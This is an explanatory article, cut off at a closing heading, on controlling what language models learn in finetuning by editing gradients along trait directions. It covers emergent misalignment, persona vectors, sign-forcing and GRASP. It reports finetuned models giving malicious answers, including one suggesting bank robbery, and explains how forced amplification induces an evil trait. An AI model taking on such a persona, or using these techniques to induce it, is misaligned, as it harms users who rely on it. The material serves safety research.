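# Controlling what a model learns in finetuning by editing its training gradients

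## Finetuning, gradients and trait directions

Finetuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it a task or a style. It costs far less than training from scratch, so most developers who adapt a model do it this way. A known weakness is that the examples can teach more than the developer intended. A model trained on flawed answers may pick up the flaw as a general habit, or take on something like a malicious character that shows up in conversations unrelated to the training data.

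One proposed remedy is to edit the gradients during training. Each training step computes a gradient, a list of numbers that the training algorithm uses to change the model. If part of the gradient would move the model toward the unwanted trait, a developer could in principle remove, reverse or redirect that part and keep the rest.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of unwanted learning is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, they found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a wider set of 48. In a control that presented the same vulnerable code as material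 for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code alone therefore cannot explain the effect, and the intent that the examples imply seems to matter.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same result as with insecure code by finetuning on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Correct advice on those subjects did not have this effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, their model finetuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

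So one narrow dataset teaches both a task (writing a certain kind of code, giving a certain kind of advice) and a persona. Gradient editing is attractive only if the two can be separated somewhere in the training signal.

### From the loss to the weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on a training example measures how badly it predicted the tokens that actually came:

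L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one that it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Papers differ in which tokens they count. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts only the assistant's replies, while *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) also counts the user's words and the system prompt.

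The model carries one long vector per token from layer to layer. Most researchers call this vector the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model used in several of these experiments, the stream has 5,120 numbers per token and passes through 48 layers. Its values on a given text are the model's activations, written h below.

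Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus from the loss backwards, one layer at a time. On the way it yields the activation gradient, ∂L/∂hₜ, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if someone nudged the activations of one layer at token t. It also yields the weight gradient, ∂L/∂W, the same quantity for the model's adjustable parameters. The two are closely tied. For a component that multiplies its input xₜ by a weight matrix W to produce yₜ,

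∂L/∂W = Σₜ (∂L/∂yₜ) xₜᵀ

A component's weight gradient is the gradient at its output multiplied by its input, summed over all tokens. Editing the activation gradient at a layer during the backward pass therefore changes the weight gradients of that layer and all earlier layers, but not later ones. An edit to the weight gradient happens after the contributions of separate tokens have been summed.

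Plain gradient descent takes a small step against the weight gradient, W ← W − η ∂L/∂W, where η is the learning rate. Most finetuning uses Adam or a variant, which rescales each entry of the gradient using a running record of past gradients. On the first step, this effectively keeps only the sign of each entry.

Nothing in this procedure moves the activations directly. They shift because the weights shift, and Grant and colleagues worked out how the two movements relate under plain gradient descent. To first order,

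Δhₜ ≈ −η Σₛ Jₜ Jₛᵀ (∂L/∂hₛ)

where s runs over all token positions and J is the matrix of derivatives of an activation with respect to the weights. The change at one token thus mixes in the gradients from all the others. When they took single training steps on 100 malicious examples and compared, the real change in activations and the negative activation gradient had a positive similarity but were far from interchangeable. The activation gradient is a useful indicator of where training is heading, and no more than that.

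### Low-rank adapters

Most of the experiments on this subject do not retrain the full weights. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains a small correction beside it:

y = W₀x + BAx

Here A maps the input down to r numbers and B maps those back up, with r much smaller than the size of W₀. The paper that introduced the method, *LoRA* (2021), put the saving for GPT-3 at up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters. Training starts with B at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) sets out, so that the adapter at first changes nothing, and afterwards the product BA can simply be added to W₀. With LoRA the weight gradient that matters is the gradient of A and B. (At the first step it is the gradient of B alone, since a zero B blocks any signal to A.)

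An adapter with r = 1 is easy to interpret because it measures how strongly the input matches one fixed vector and adds another fixed vector to the output in proportion. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* finetuned a Qwen model on bad medical advice using nine such adapters, and found that two tracked medical content while six tracked misalignment in general. Strengthening only the six produced misaligned answers 52% of the time, none of them about medicine. Strengthening the medical pair while reversing the six brought misalignment down to 13%, and 30% of the answers discussed medicine although no question had mentioned it.

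This is decent evidence that a single dataset taught the model two partly separable lessons, and the gradient must have carried both. But the separation is not clean, because when the researchers strengthened only the medical pair, 75% of answers were misaligned, most of them in non-medical ways.

Nadaf tested whether the first Adam step on insecure code already raises the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, relative to aligned ones. It does, and in 69% of the question groups the increase is larger than from a first step on the same code with an educational framing. But the difference is only about 7% of what the two datasets share, and a first step on harmless chat text aligned with the shift toward misaligned answers slightly better than insecure code did. The persona signal is therefore present from the first step, but it is a small part of an update that mostly has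 little to do with malice.

Researchers disagree about why training leads to general misalignment rather than misalignment confined to one topic. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that the general solution is more stable and has lower loss.

### Trait directions

Editing the part of a gradient that concerns a trait requires locating the trait in the model. The working assumption is that many traits correspond to a direction in activation space, and that moving the activations along this direction makes the model show more of the trait. A trait direction computed from a difference of average activations is called a persona vector, a term from Chen and colleagues (2025).

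Grant and colleagues follow their recipe. For the trait "evil", the model answers a set of suitable questions twice, once under a system prompt that tells it to be an evil assistant and once under a prompt that tells it to be a helpful one. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep a pair only if the evil answer scores at least 50 out of 100 for evil and the helpful answer scores below 50. They average the activations over the tokens of the answers, separately at every layer, and subtract:

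v = h̄(trait) − h̄(no trait)

The result is one vector per layer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, they mostly use the vector from layer 20, as does *Inoculation Adapters* (2026).

An evil answer differs from a helpful one in its words and topics as well as its malice, so a vector of this kind can capture all three. Nadaf avoids this problem by running his model on the same answer after two different system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. Because the answer is the same, the difference in activations can only reflect who is supposed to be talking.

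The other common source of trait directions is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature or latent, has its own direction. Wang and colleagues built a dictionary of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o and compared how active each was before and after finetuning on bad advice. They took the 1,000 with promising increases, tested each one's effect on the model's behaviour, and kept ten. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains that the most powerful, named the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. This search required a model that was already misaligned. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) selects features by contrasting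 texts that show the trait with texts that do not, which doesn't require a misaligned model.

Researchers usually check a trait direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes: h′ = h + λv, where λ sets the strength. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that adding a misalignment direction to a normal chat model at a single middle layer produced misaligned answers up to 50% of the time. Wang and colleagues suppressed misalignment in their finetuned models by subtracting the toxic persona feature's direction, nearly completely for the model finetuned on insecure code and less so for the one finetuned on bad legal advice. A related operation, ablation, removes the activations' component along the direction. Ablating a separate direction at each layer cut one Qwen model's rate of misaligned answers from 11.25%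 to zero.

Steering a model while it is in use doesn't change its weights, so the developer has to keep steering for as long as the model is used. Preventative steering is a different technique, which adds the vector during finetuning and removes it afterwards. Steering is also crude, and OpenAI notes that answers steered hard enough to become misaligned are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly.

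A trait can also have more than one direction. *Convergent Linear Representations* also reports training a single rank-1 adapter that made the model misaligned. The vector this adapter wrote into the residual stream had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the paper's difference-of-means direction at the same layer, yet the two vectors produced much the same behaviour. Blocking one direction may therefore not be enough to block a trait.

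### Amplifying and attenuating gradients

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, which makes signs easy to muddle. The convention here, which Grant and colleagues also use, is to take the negative activation gradient, −∂L/∂hₜ, the direction in which a descent step would push the activations if it could act on them directly. If its component along the trait direction v is positive, the signal is amplifying, since a step would raise the trait. If the component is negative, the signal is attenuating. The cosine puts this on a scale from −1 to 1:

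Cₜ = cos(−∂L/∂hₜ, v) = (−∂L/∂hₜ · v) / (‖∂L/∂hₜ‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose a model has only two activation numbers, where the first represents the trait and the second helps with the task. The trait direction is then v = (1, 0). If the activation gradient at some token is (−0.3, −0.4), the negative gradient is (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. Its component along v is 0.3, so the cosine is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and the signal is amplifying. The negative gradient also has a component of 0.4 in the direction that helps with the task. If the gradient were (0.3, −0.4) instead, the cosine would be −0.6 and the signal would be attenuating, but the task component would still be 0.4.

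Deleting the trait component in this example leaves the task part of the push unchanged, because the two axes are perpendicular. If the trait direction were tilted toward the task axis, at (0.8, 0.6), deleting the component along it would shrink the task part from 0.4 to 0.112.

Real cosines are much smaller, because activation space has thousands of dimensions and most of the gradient is unrelated to the trait. On malicious training data, Grant and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.0122 along the evil vector before any finetuning, compared with roughly zero along a random direction. The sign is informative but doesn't determine what the model will learn. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the starting average was slightly attenuating, at −0.0013, yet ordinary finetuning still raised the trait score from 1.6 to 94.1.

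### Scoring a trait

Another language model assigns those scores. In Grant and colleagues' setup, the finetuned model answers 20 open-ended questions ten times each, and GPT-4.1-mini rates every answer from 0 to 100 against a written description of the trait. Studies of emergent misalignment usually rate alignment instead, so a low score is bad, and report the percentage of answers scoring below 30.

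The judge also separately scores each answer's coherence, meaning whether it is well formed and fits the question. This score is essential for evaluating any method that interferes with training, because a broken model can score low for evil simply by producing nonsense. Grant and colleagues print the output of a model whose training had collapsed, a string of disconnected function words, which the judge scored 0 for evil and 0 for coherence. On the trait score alone, that would count as a perfect defence. Studies that report percentages guard against the same error with a minimum coherence score, typically counting an answer as misaligned only if its coherence reaches about 50.

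A model can write coherent, harmless text without having learned anything from the finetuning data, so a fair test of gradient editing also needs to measure how well the model does the intended task.

The numbers also depend on the judge. When Grant and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B re-score 192,000 answers, none of their significant comparisons reversed, but individual models' average scores moved by up to 31.9 points. The two judges agreed less well on coherence. In the experiments on evil, one scored 3.83% of answers below 50 and the other 9.09%. Comparisons within a study are therefore much safer than comparisons between studies, especially when the studies also use different questions.

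A single rate also may not show what kind of misalignment is present. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, including deception and discrimination, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in which behaviours had changed. A defence that halves the overall rate may therefore leave one of these behaviours as frequent as before.

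## Removing or reversing the gradient along a trait direction

The most direct way to edit a gradient is to change only its component along a trait direction. Grant and colleagues tested this by finetuning a model on malicious answers while editing the component along the evil vector at every token and every layer. Deleting the component made no measurable difference to how evil the model became. Forcing the component to push the model away from the trait kept it almost free of evil for one pass through the data, but after a three-pass run the model produced only nonsense.

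Removing the gradient's component along the evil direction has no effect, but reversing it has a large one. The difference comes partly from the exact form of the edits and partly from the limits on what an update to a single layer can change.

### Removal and sign-forcing

Let g be the negative activation gradient at one token, so that a positive component along the trait direction is amplifying. Let v be the trait direction, scaled to length 1. The component of g along v is the number s = g · v, and the part of g that lies along v is the vector sv. The edits replace g with a new vector g̃:

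Removal: g̃ = g − sv

Forced attenuating: g̃ = g − sv − |s|v

Forced amplifying: g̃ = g − sv + |s|v

All three edits begin by deleting the gradient's component along v. Sign-forcing then puts back a component of the same size, always with the chosen sign. Under forced attenuation, a negative component stays as it was and a positive one is flipped to a negative one of the same size. Clipping, a milder edit, would set positive components to zero and keep negative ones, but Grant and colleagues list only the three edits above.

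In the earlier model with two activation numbers, v = (1, 0) represents the trait and the second number helps with the task. The table shows each edit applied to one amplifying token and one weakly attenuating token.

| Token | Negative gradient g | Removal | Forced attenuating | Forced amplifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifying | (0.3, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) | (−0.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Attenuating | (−0.1, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) | (−0.1, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.4) |
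| Sum | (0.2, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (−0.4, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.8) |

In ordinary training, the two tokens' pushes partly cancel, leaving a net push of 0.2 toward the trait. Removal eliminates that net push. Under forced attenuation, the two pushes no longer cancel, so they produce a net push of 0.4 away from the trait.

With many tokens, the gap can be very large. Suppose 510 tokens each have a component of 0.1 and 490 each have −0.1. The ordinary sum is 2, while the sum under forced attenuation is −100. Sign-forcing is therefore a much stronger intervention than the phrase "reversing the gradient" implies. Real updates also weight each token by its input, so these plain sums are only a guide.

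Forced attenuation also harms the task more than removal does when the trait direction overlaps with the task direction. With v tilted to (0.8, 0.6), removal only shrinks the task part of the amplifying token's push. Forced attenuation turns the push into (−0.468, −0.176), so the token pushes the model away from the task as well as the trait.

Grant and colleagues edit the gradient at the output of each transformer block, which most papers call a layer. The edited gradient replaces the original and flows backwards into that block's weights and to the earlier blocks, where they repeat the edit. The forward pass doesn't change, so the model computes its predictions and loss as it would in undefended finetuning.

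### What removal blocks

For a single matrix, removal does exactly what one would hope. Suppose that a matrix W turns an input x into activations h = Wx. With removal, a step of plain gradient descent changes W by

ΔW = η Σₜ g̃ₜ xₜᵀ

Now give the updated matrix any input x, whether or not it appeared in training. The change in its output along v is

vᵀ ΔW x = η Σₜ (v · g̃ₜ)(xₜ · x) = 0

because removal has made every v · g̃ₜ zero. The matrix can learn whatever else the data teach, but for a given input its output along v stays where it was.

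For example, suppose the input is (1, 2), the negative gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and the learning rate is 0.1. An ordinary step adds the rows (0.03, 0.06) and (0.04, 0.08) to W, which changes the output for the same input by (0.15, 0.2). With removal, the first row of the update is zero, so the output changes by (0, 0.2), leaving the trait number unchanged and raising the task number as much as before.

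*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sum to show that the weight gradient from n tokens has rank at most n. However large the matrix, each update can change the layer's output only along combinations of the n output gradients. If v is removed from each of those gradients, their combinations have no component along v either.

The result also holds for the low-rank adapters that Grant and colleagues used, where only the matrix B writes to the output. B starts at zero, so under plain gradient descent with the gradient along v removed, the adapter's output never has a component along v.

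### What removal leaves open

Training a full network can get around this in several ways. The most mundane is through the optimiser. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but Grant and colleagues trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which can tilt it back toward a direction that the edit removed. For example, suppose v = (0.8, 0.6) and the remaining gradient is (0.6, −0.8), which is perpendicular to v. Adam's first step turns this gradient into roughly (1, −1), which has a component of 0.2 along v.

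Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured such a leak in a different task. They trained three chat models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and projected the weight gradients of those examples away from a small set of directions associated with refusal. Most of the edit survived AdamW's rescaling. The rescaled gradient's component within those directions was 3.6% to 4.7% of its total length, about 86% less than without the projection.

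A leak of a few per cent would be harmless in many settings, but the component at issue in the evil experiment is itself small, so the leak could matter if it consistently pointed toward the trait. The refusal experiment doesn't show whether it would, because that experiment edited weight gradients and tested a different behaviour.

Changes in earlier layers can also move the activation along v. The derivation holds the input x fixed, but training the earlier layers changes x, and W may already convert some harmless-looking input into trait activation. For example, if W has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), its trait output is the sum of its two inputs. After removal, only the task push of (0, 0.4) remains at the output. Backpropagating it through W gives a push of (0, 0.4) on the input. This has no component along v = (1, 0), so a second removal leaves it unchanged. But if the earlier layer moves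 the input by (0, 0.4), W changes the output by (0.4, 0.4), so the trait output rises as much as the task output even though both layers' gradients were edited.

Grant and colleagues make the same point in general form in an appendix relating activation gradients to activation changes. Their first-order formula multiplies the gradients by matrices JₜJₛᵀ, which describe how the shared weights tie one activation to another. For the single matrix above, each of these is the number xₜ · xₛ times the identity, so a gradient without a component along v produces a change without one. In a deep network the matrices mix directions, so this is no longer guaranteed. When the researchers took single undefended steps on malicious examples, the activations moved toward the evil vector on average only in the later layers, even though the gradient was already amplifying.

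The derivation also does not hold exactly for attention inside each transformer block. A block first runs attention, which moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The derivation is exact for the last matrix of the feed-forward network because this matrix writes directly to the block's output, where the gradient is edited. Attention writes earlier, so some of its gradient passes back through the feed-forward network after the edit and can regain a component along v.

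These leaks are side effects, and they could lower the trait as easily as raise it. Other routes can do what the loss rewards. Later layers, for instance, remain free to read v more strongly. A feed-forward network has one matrix that reads from the residual stream and another that writes to it. Katz and colleagues show that a training step adds copies of the input to the reading matrix, or subtracts them. For one of its units, whose reading weights are w, the change is

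Δw = −η Σₜ δₜ xₜ

where δₜ is the gradient at that unit for token t. The component of this change along v depends on xₜ · v, which is how much of the trait direction the input already contains. Removal edits gradients and leaves the inputs alone, so if malicious text activates v, units that help predict malicious text can learn to respond more to it. Suppose the activation along v stays at 2 while the weight that reads it rises from 0.5 to 1. The unit's response to v doubles, although nothing has changed along v itself.

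Training may also use other directions, such as the second of the two nearly perpendicular misalignment vectors described earlier, so removal rules out only one kind of change. Whether this prevents the trait depends on how easily the model can learn it another way, which has to be tested by experiment.

### The experiment on evil data

Grant and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious training examples for one epoch (147 updates). They trained rank-64 adapters and applied the edits at all 28 blocks. As a control, they repeated every edit along a random direction instead of the evil vector. They also combined the edits with preventative steering and inoculation prompting, but the runs without either defence are the clearest test of the edits' own effect.

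| Edit | Evil score, edit along evil vector | Coherence | Evil score, edit along random direction | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 89.4 |
| Removal | 89.6 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 89.1 |
| Forced attenuating | 0.5 | 81.8 | 91.5 | 88.3 |
| Forced amplifying | 96.1 | 31.0 | 91.8 | 88.8 |

The difference between 90.0 and 89.6 is well within the margin of error of about one point for each score. That margin reflects variation between answers, not between repeated training runs, so even differences of a few points deserve little weight. The fall from 90.0 to 0.5 is far too large for this uncertainty to matter.

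An earlier version of the paper reported the same pattern under a different learning-rate schedule, with scores of 76.4 for undefended finetuning, 78.2 with removal, 9.1 with forced attenuation and 93.8 with forced amplification. The ordering therefore seems fairly robust, but the exact strength of the protection varies.

Forcing the sign along a random direction left both the evil score and coherence almost unchanged. This suggests that the low evil score depends on the direction chosen, rather than on a general disruption of learning, which sign-forcing might cause by stopping tokens' gradients from cancelling. The control isn't perfect, because gradients may have larger components along a persona vector than along a random one, which would make forcing their sign a stronger intervention. A comparison with an unrelated trait direction along which gradients have similarly large components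 would be more convincing.

Forced attenuation lowered coherence modestly, by about eight points. Forced amplification lowered it by 58 points, so its score of 96.1 comes from text that is often barely readable. Amplification also had little room to raise the score, which was already at 90.

Data with no malice provide a better test of amplification. When the same researchers finetuned the model on normal answers, its evil score was 0.0 without any edit and 97.7 at the end of the epoch with forced amplification along the evil vector. The training text contained no evil answers to imitate, so the edit alone produced the trait, but coherence had fallen to 47.5 by then.

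They also report a peak score of 98.4 for the normal data. This is the highest evil score among the final model and the checkpoints saved during training, counting only those with an average coherence of at least 20. Reporting the peak favours the claim that amplification induces evil, but it makes little difference here because the peak is less than a point above the final score. The low coherence threshold is a bigger concern, because even the final model would not meet the usual threshold of 50.

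Forced attenuation and forced amplification show that a sustained push along the evil vector can suppress the trait or create it. Removal shows that finetuning can teach the trait even when the gradient along that vector is removed. Pushing along a direction can therefore be a good way to control a behaviour even if the training data don't teach the behaviour mainly through that direction.

The evidence comes from one model and one trait. It includes no measure of performance on a useful task, and this gap is especially serious for forced attenuation.

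### Why longer training collapses

Grant and colleagues stopped after one epoch because sign-forcing becomes unstable. Under forced amplification on evil data, the training loss fell to 2.03, then climbed back to 3.29 before the epoch ended. Under forced attenuation, the loss began to rise toward the end of the epoch.

They also continued forced attenuation for three epochs in an older run with an earlier version of the evil vector. The loss again reached a minimum of 2.03, this time about halfway through the first epoch, and then rose steadily to 7.61. This means the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 0.13 to about 0.0005. The final model scored 0.0 for both evil and coherence.

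Activations measured during the run show that forced attenuation failed because it pushed the network well outside the range in which it can produce language. At layer 20, the average activation along the evil vector began at −22.8. (The zero point is arbitrary, so only changes in this number are meaningful.) Undefended finetuning raised it to −16.8 as the model became more evil. Three epochs of forced attenuation lowered it to −859.8, a change roughly 140 times as large in the opposite direction.

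Ordinary training limits how far the activations move along the trait direction. As the model learns to predict the malicious text, the gradients stop pushing toward more of the trait overall. In an undefended run, the average cosine along the evil vector went from 0.0122 to −0.0041 as the model acquired the trait. By then, tokens that push toward the trait and tokens that push away from it roughly balance. Sign-forcing removes this limit because it makes every token push the same way at every step, however far the activations have already moved. It flips even the gradients that would pull the activations back when they move too far.

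The one-epoch result therefore depends partly on the learning rate schedule and when training stopped. The learning rate fell to zero by the last update of the one-epoch runs, but was still at 69% of its peak after the first epoch of the three-epoch schedule. Grant and colleagues so treat the manipulations as evidence about the direction of the effect, not as a practical defence. A usable version would need to weaken the manipulation as the activation along v falls, or limit how far the activation can move.

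### A toy model with two routes

A small calculation helps to show how removal and reversal can behave so differently. It is purely an illustration and does not come from any of the papers. Suppose that the training data call for a total trait level of 1, and that the model can supply it along the watched direction, in amount a, or by another path, in amount b. The loss is

L = (1 − a − b)²

Both amounts start at zero, and the remaining error is E = 1 − a − b. Gradient descent raises both amounts in proportion to E, with a learning rate of 1 for the watched direction and 0.1 for the other path. For small steps, a then grows at the rate 2E and b at 0.2E.

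In undefended training the error shrinks as exp(−2.2t), where t is training time, and reaches 1% of its starting value at about t = 2.1. The watched direction ends up with a = 0.91 and the other path with b = 0.09. The other path could have supplied the whole trait, but the faster path removed most of the error before the slower one had grown much. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a similar effect in a simple example, a network that sorts points in a plane into two classes. When a slight shift of the points let horizontal position alone separate the classes, the network learned to use it and ignored vertical position. Examples that the network already classifies correctly contribute little gradient, so little remains for learning the slower feature.

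With removal, a stays at zero, so only b can reduce the error. The error shrinks as exp(−0.2t), eleven times more slowly than in undefended training. At t = 2.1, when undefended training is 99% complete, b is only about 0.34, but it still reaches 1 eventually. In this model, removal would therefore look like a partial defence in a short run, even though it fails in a long one.

Reversing the gradient on a instead makes a fall at the rate 2E while b rises at 0.2E. The error grows as exp(1.8t), reaching about 44 times its starting value by t = 2.1, because each fall in a increases the error and the larger error makes a fall faster. The total trait level keeps dropping, as the evil score did, but the model fits the data less and less well. This resembles the collapse in the three-epoch run, where the loss and the displacement along the evil vector both grew out of control.

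The measured score of 89.6 does not fit a slow alternative route. If removal had slowed the learning of evil elevenfold, the model would probably have ended the epoch with a noticeably lower score. Apparently, either the real alternative routes are not slow or the watched direction carried little of the learning in the first place. However, these scores are from the end of the epoch. If undefended finetuning came close to 90 early on, a model that learned half as fast could have caught up by the end, and only scores from intermediate checkpoints would show the delay.

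If the other path is fast instead, with a learning rate of 10 for b rather than 0.1, and the gradient on a is still reversed, b rises faster than a falls. The error shrinks to zero, and the model settles at a = −0.11 and b = 1.11. The total is 1, so the model learns the full trait despite the reversal. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment, where forced attenuation lowered the evil score to 0.5.

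The most likely explanation is cancellation between tokens, which a model with a single error term leaves out. Removal deletes only the net push along v, which is small because amplifying and attenuating tokens largely offset each other. Forced attenuation makes every token's component point away from the trait, so the components add up at full size. A push that strong could outpace even fast alternative routes to the trait for an epoch. Reversing only the average component along v, while leaving the differences between tokens intact, would be an easy test of this conjecture. If it is right, this gentler reversal should protect the model much less than forced attenuation did.

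## Projecting the weight update away from an unwanted direction

Removal and sign-forcing edit activation gradients one token at a time. A developer can also edit the weight gradient, after backpropagation has summed the tokens' contributions. GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns) does this to prevent unwanted traits. It finetunes the model once without protection, finds the largest change in each weight matrix, and then finetunes the original model while blocking that change.

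*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRASP cut misaligned answers from 59.1% to zero after training on insecure code, with almost no loss on the task. However, most of that 59.1% were incoherent answers, and the method depends on the largest change being the unwanted one. Gradient surgery, an older family of methods, instead takes the direction from a second training objective.

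### Directions that read and write

A trait direction in activation space is a single vector. A weight matrix reads one vector and writes another, so a direction in weight space is a pair: v for what the layer reads and u for what it writes, both scaled to length 1. (In the previous section, v stood for the trait direction.) The matrix uvᵀ writes u in proportion to how strongly the input matches v. The amount of this pattern in a weight gradient G is a single number, uᵀGv, and subtracting it gives

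G̃ = G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ

Subtracting the pair only stops the layer from learning to write u in response to v. This is narrower than removing u from every token's output gradient, which, for a single matrix, prevents the step from changing the output along u for any input.

For example, let u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6), and let the negative gradient G have rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). Then uᵀGv = 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2. The matrix 2uvᵀ has rows (1.6, 1.2) and (0, 0), so subtracting it from G leaves rows (−0.6, 0.8) and (3, 1). The table shows how a step with learning rate 1 changes the layer's output for two inputs.

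| Input | Ordinary step | Pair removed | All writing along u removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6), which equals v | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| (−0.6, 0.8), perpendicular to v | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |

With the pair removed, the layer can still learn to write u when it reads something other than v.

The broader edit has already failed once on weight gradients. Nadaf took up to 12 persona directions from the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and removed the part of the gradient that would write along them while he finetuned the model on reckless financial advice. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the edit. When he instead kept only that part of the gradient, the misalignment rate was 11.5%, and the model learned the financial task about half as well. Training along these directions could thus teach misalignment, but the model also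 learned it without them. Grant and colleagues' removal experiment gave a similar result.

### How GRASP works

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues take their directions from weight changes instead of activations. They start from how a dataset comes about. Whoever commissioned the insecure code asked for hidden vulnerabilities, so every example carries both a task (writing vulnerable code) and a persona (someone concealing malicious intent). They describe the model's answer y to a prompt x as a mixture over personas p:

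P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) P(p | x)

Finetuning raises the probability of the malicious persona for every prompt, including prompts that have nothing to do with code. On this account, the persona's contribution to the weight change should be much the same in every example, while the task's contribution varies with the kind of code. The persona should therefore stand out as the largest single pattern in the total change. The procedure follows from this:

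1. Finetune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way, and record the final change ΔW to each weight matrix.
2. Split each ΔW into a sum of pairs, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, ordered from largest to smallest. This is the singular value decomposition. Keep only u₁ and v₁.
3. Discard the trained adapters and return to the original model with fresh ones.
4. Finetune again on the same data, subtracting the component along u₁v₁ᵀ from each matrix's gradient at every step.

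If the first run's change to a matrix had rows (4, 3) and (−0.6, 0.8), the decomposition would give σ₁ = 5 and σ₂ = 1, with u₁ = (1, 0) and v₁ = (0.8, 0.6). GRASP would block the pair (u₁, v₁), which is the one in the table above. The 32-billion-parameter model in the main experiment has 448 such matrices, and GRASP blocks one pair in each.

The procedure needs no labelled examples of the trait. It requires an extra finetuning run, but the subtraction itself takes little computation. Under plain gradient descent on the full matrix, the procedure keeps u₁ᵀWv₁ at its pretrained value while changing the gradient as little as possible.

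### Assumptions and guarantees

Two theorems set out when this should work. They split the gradient of training example i at one matrix into a trait part and a task part, gᵢ = gᵢˢ + gᵢᵀ, and rest on three assumptions:

- The trait is coherent. Every example pushes along the same pair, gᵢˢ = αᵢ u_S v_Sᵀ, with a positive strength αᵢ that averages ᾱ.
- The task is complex. Its gradient is gᵢᵀ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is the average and ξᵢ is noise with mean zero and expected squared size at most τ². The average is spread roughly evenly over r pairs, so its largest singular value is at most ‖μ‖/√r.
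- The trait is surprising. Its strength ᾱ is much larger than both ‖μ‖ and τ/√N, where N is the number of examples.

The third assumption rests on the idea that a pretrained model can already write code but assigns low probability to the author hiding malicious intent, so the persona produces a larger gradient than the coding skill.

Let c be the overlap between the pair that GRASP finds and the true trait pair, c = |u₁ᵀu_S| |v₁ᵀv_S|, which is 1 for a perfect match. Theorem 1 gives the lower bound

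c ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N))

The proof starts from the first run's update, which is roughly N times the average gradient. Ignoring noise, the update's component along the true trait pair is at least N(ᾱ − ‖μ‖/√r), and its component along the top pair must be at least as large. The task can contribute at most N‖μ‖/√r to the component along the top pair, so the rest must come from that pair's overlap with the trait. More data shrinks only the noise term, while the task term depends on how strong the trait is and how varied the task is.

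If the task average is a quarter as strong as the trait and spreads over 25 pairs, the guaranteed overlap is 0.9, ignoring noise. If it is half as strong but concentrated in one pair, the guaranteed overlap is 0. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues see this as an advantage, arguing that the method is right not to identify a trait that isn't dominant. But GRASP blocks the top pair in every matrix, whether or not the theorem's assumptions hold.

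The paper's measurements suggest the guarantee is weak in practice. For the model trained on bad medical advice, the largest singular value was on average 2.3 times the second. If the first belongs to the trait and the second to the strongest part of the task, Theorem 1 guarantees an overlap of only about 1 − 2/2.3 = 0.13, and a more general theorem in the appendix guarantees about 0.4. At the best layer the ratio was 7, for which Theorem 1 guarantees 0.71. These are worst-case figures, so the real overlap could be much higher.

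According to Theorem 2, the projection in the second run removes nearly all of the trait part of any future gradient and at most a fraction of order 1/√r of the task part. With 25 equally strong task pairs, that is up to about 20% of the average task gradient. But the proof underestimates how much of the trait part remains. It treats the remainder as proportional to 1 − c, where c is the overlap, but by Pythagoras it is proportional to √(1 − c²). An overlap of 0.9 therefore leaves 44% of the trait gradient's length, not 10%. The remainder still vanishes as c approaches 1, but more slowly than the proof implies.

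Theorem 2 also assumes that the trait uses the same pair throughout training, so the theorem cannot rule out a switch to another pair once the first is blocked. Nadaf's finding that the persona signal makes up only a small part of the first training step makes the third assumption less plausible for his model. It does not refute the assumption, because he measured an effect on answers rather than the size of each gradient component.

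### What the optimiser lets back in

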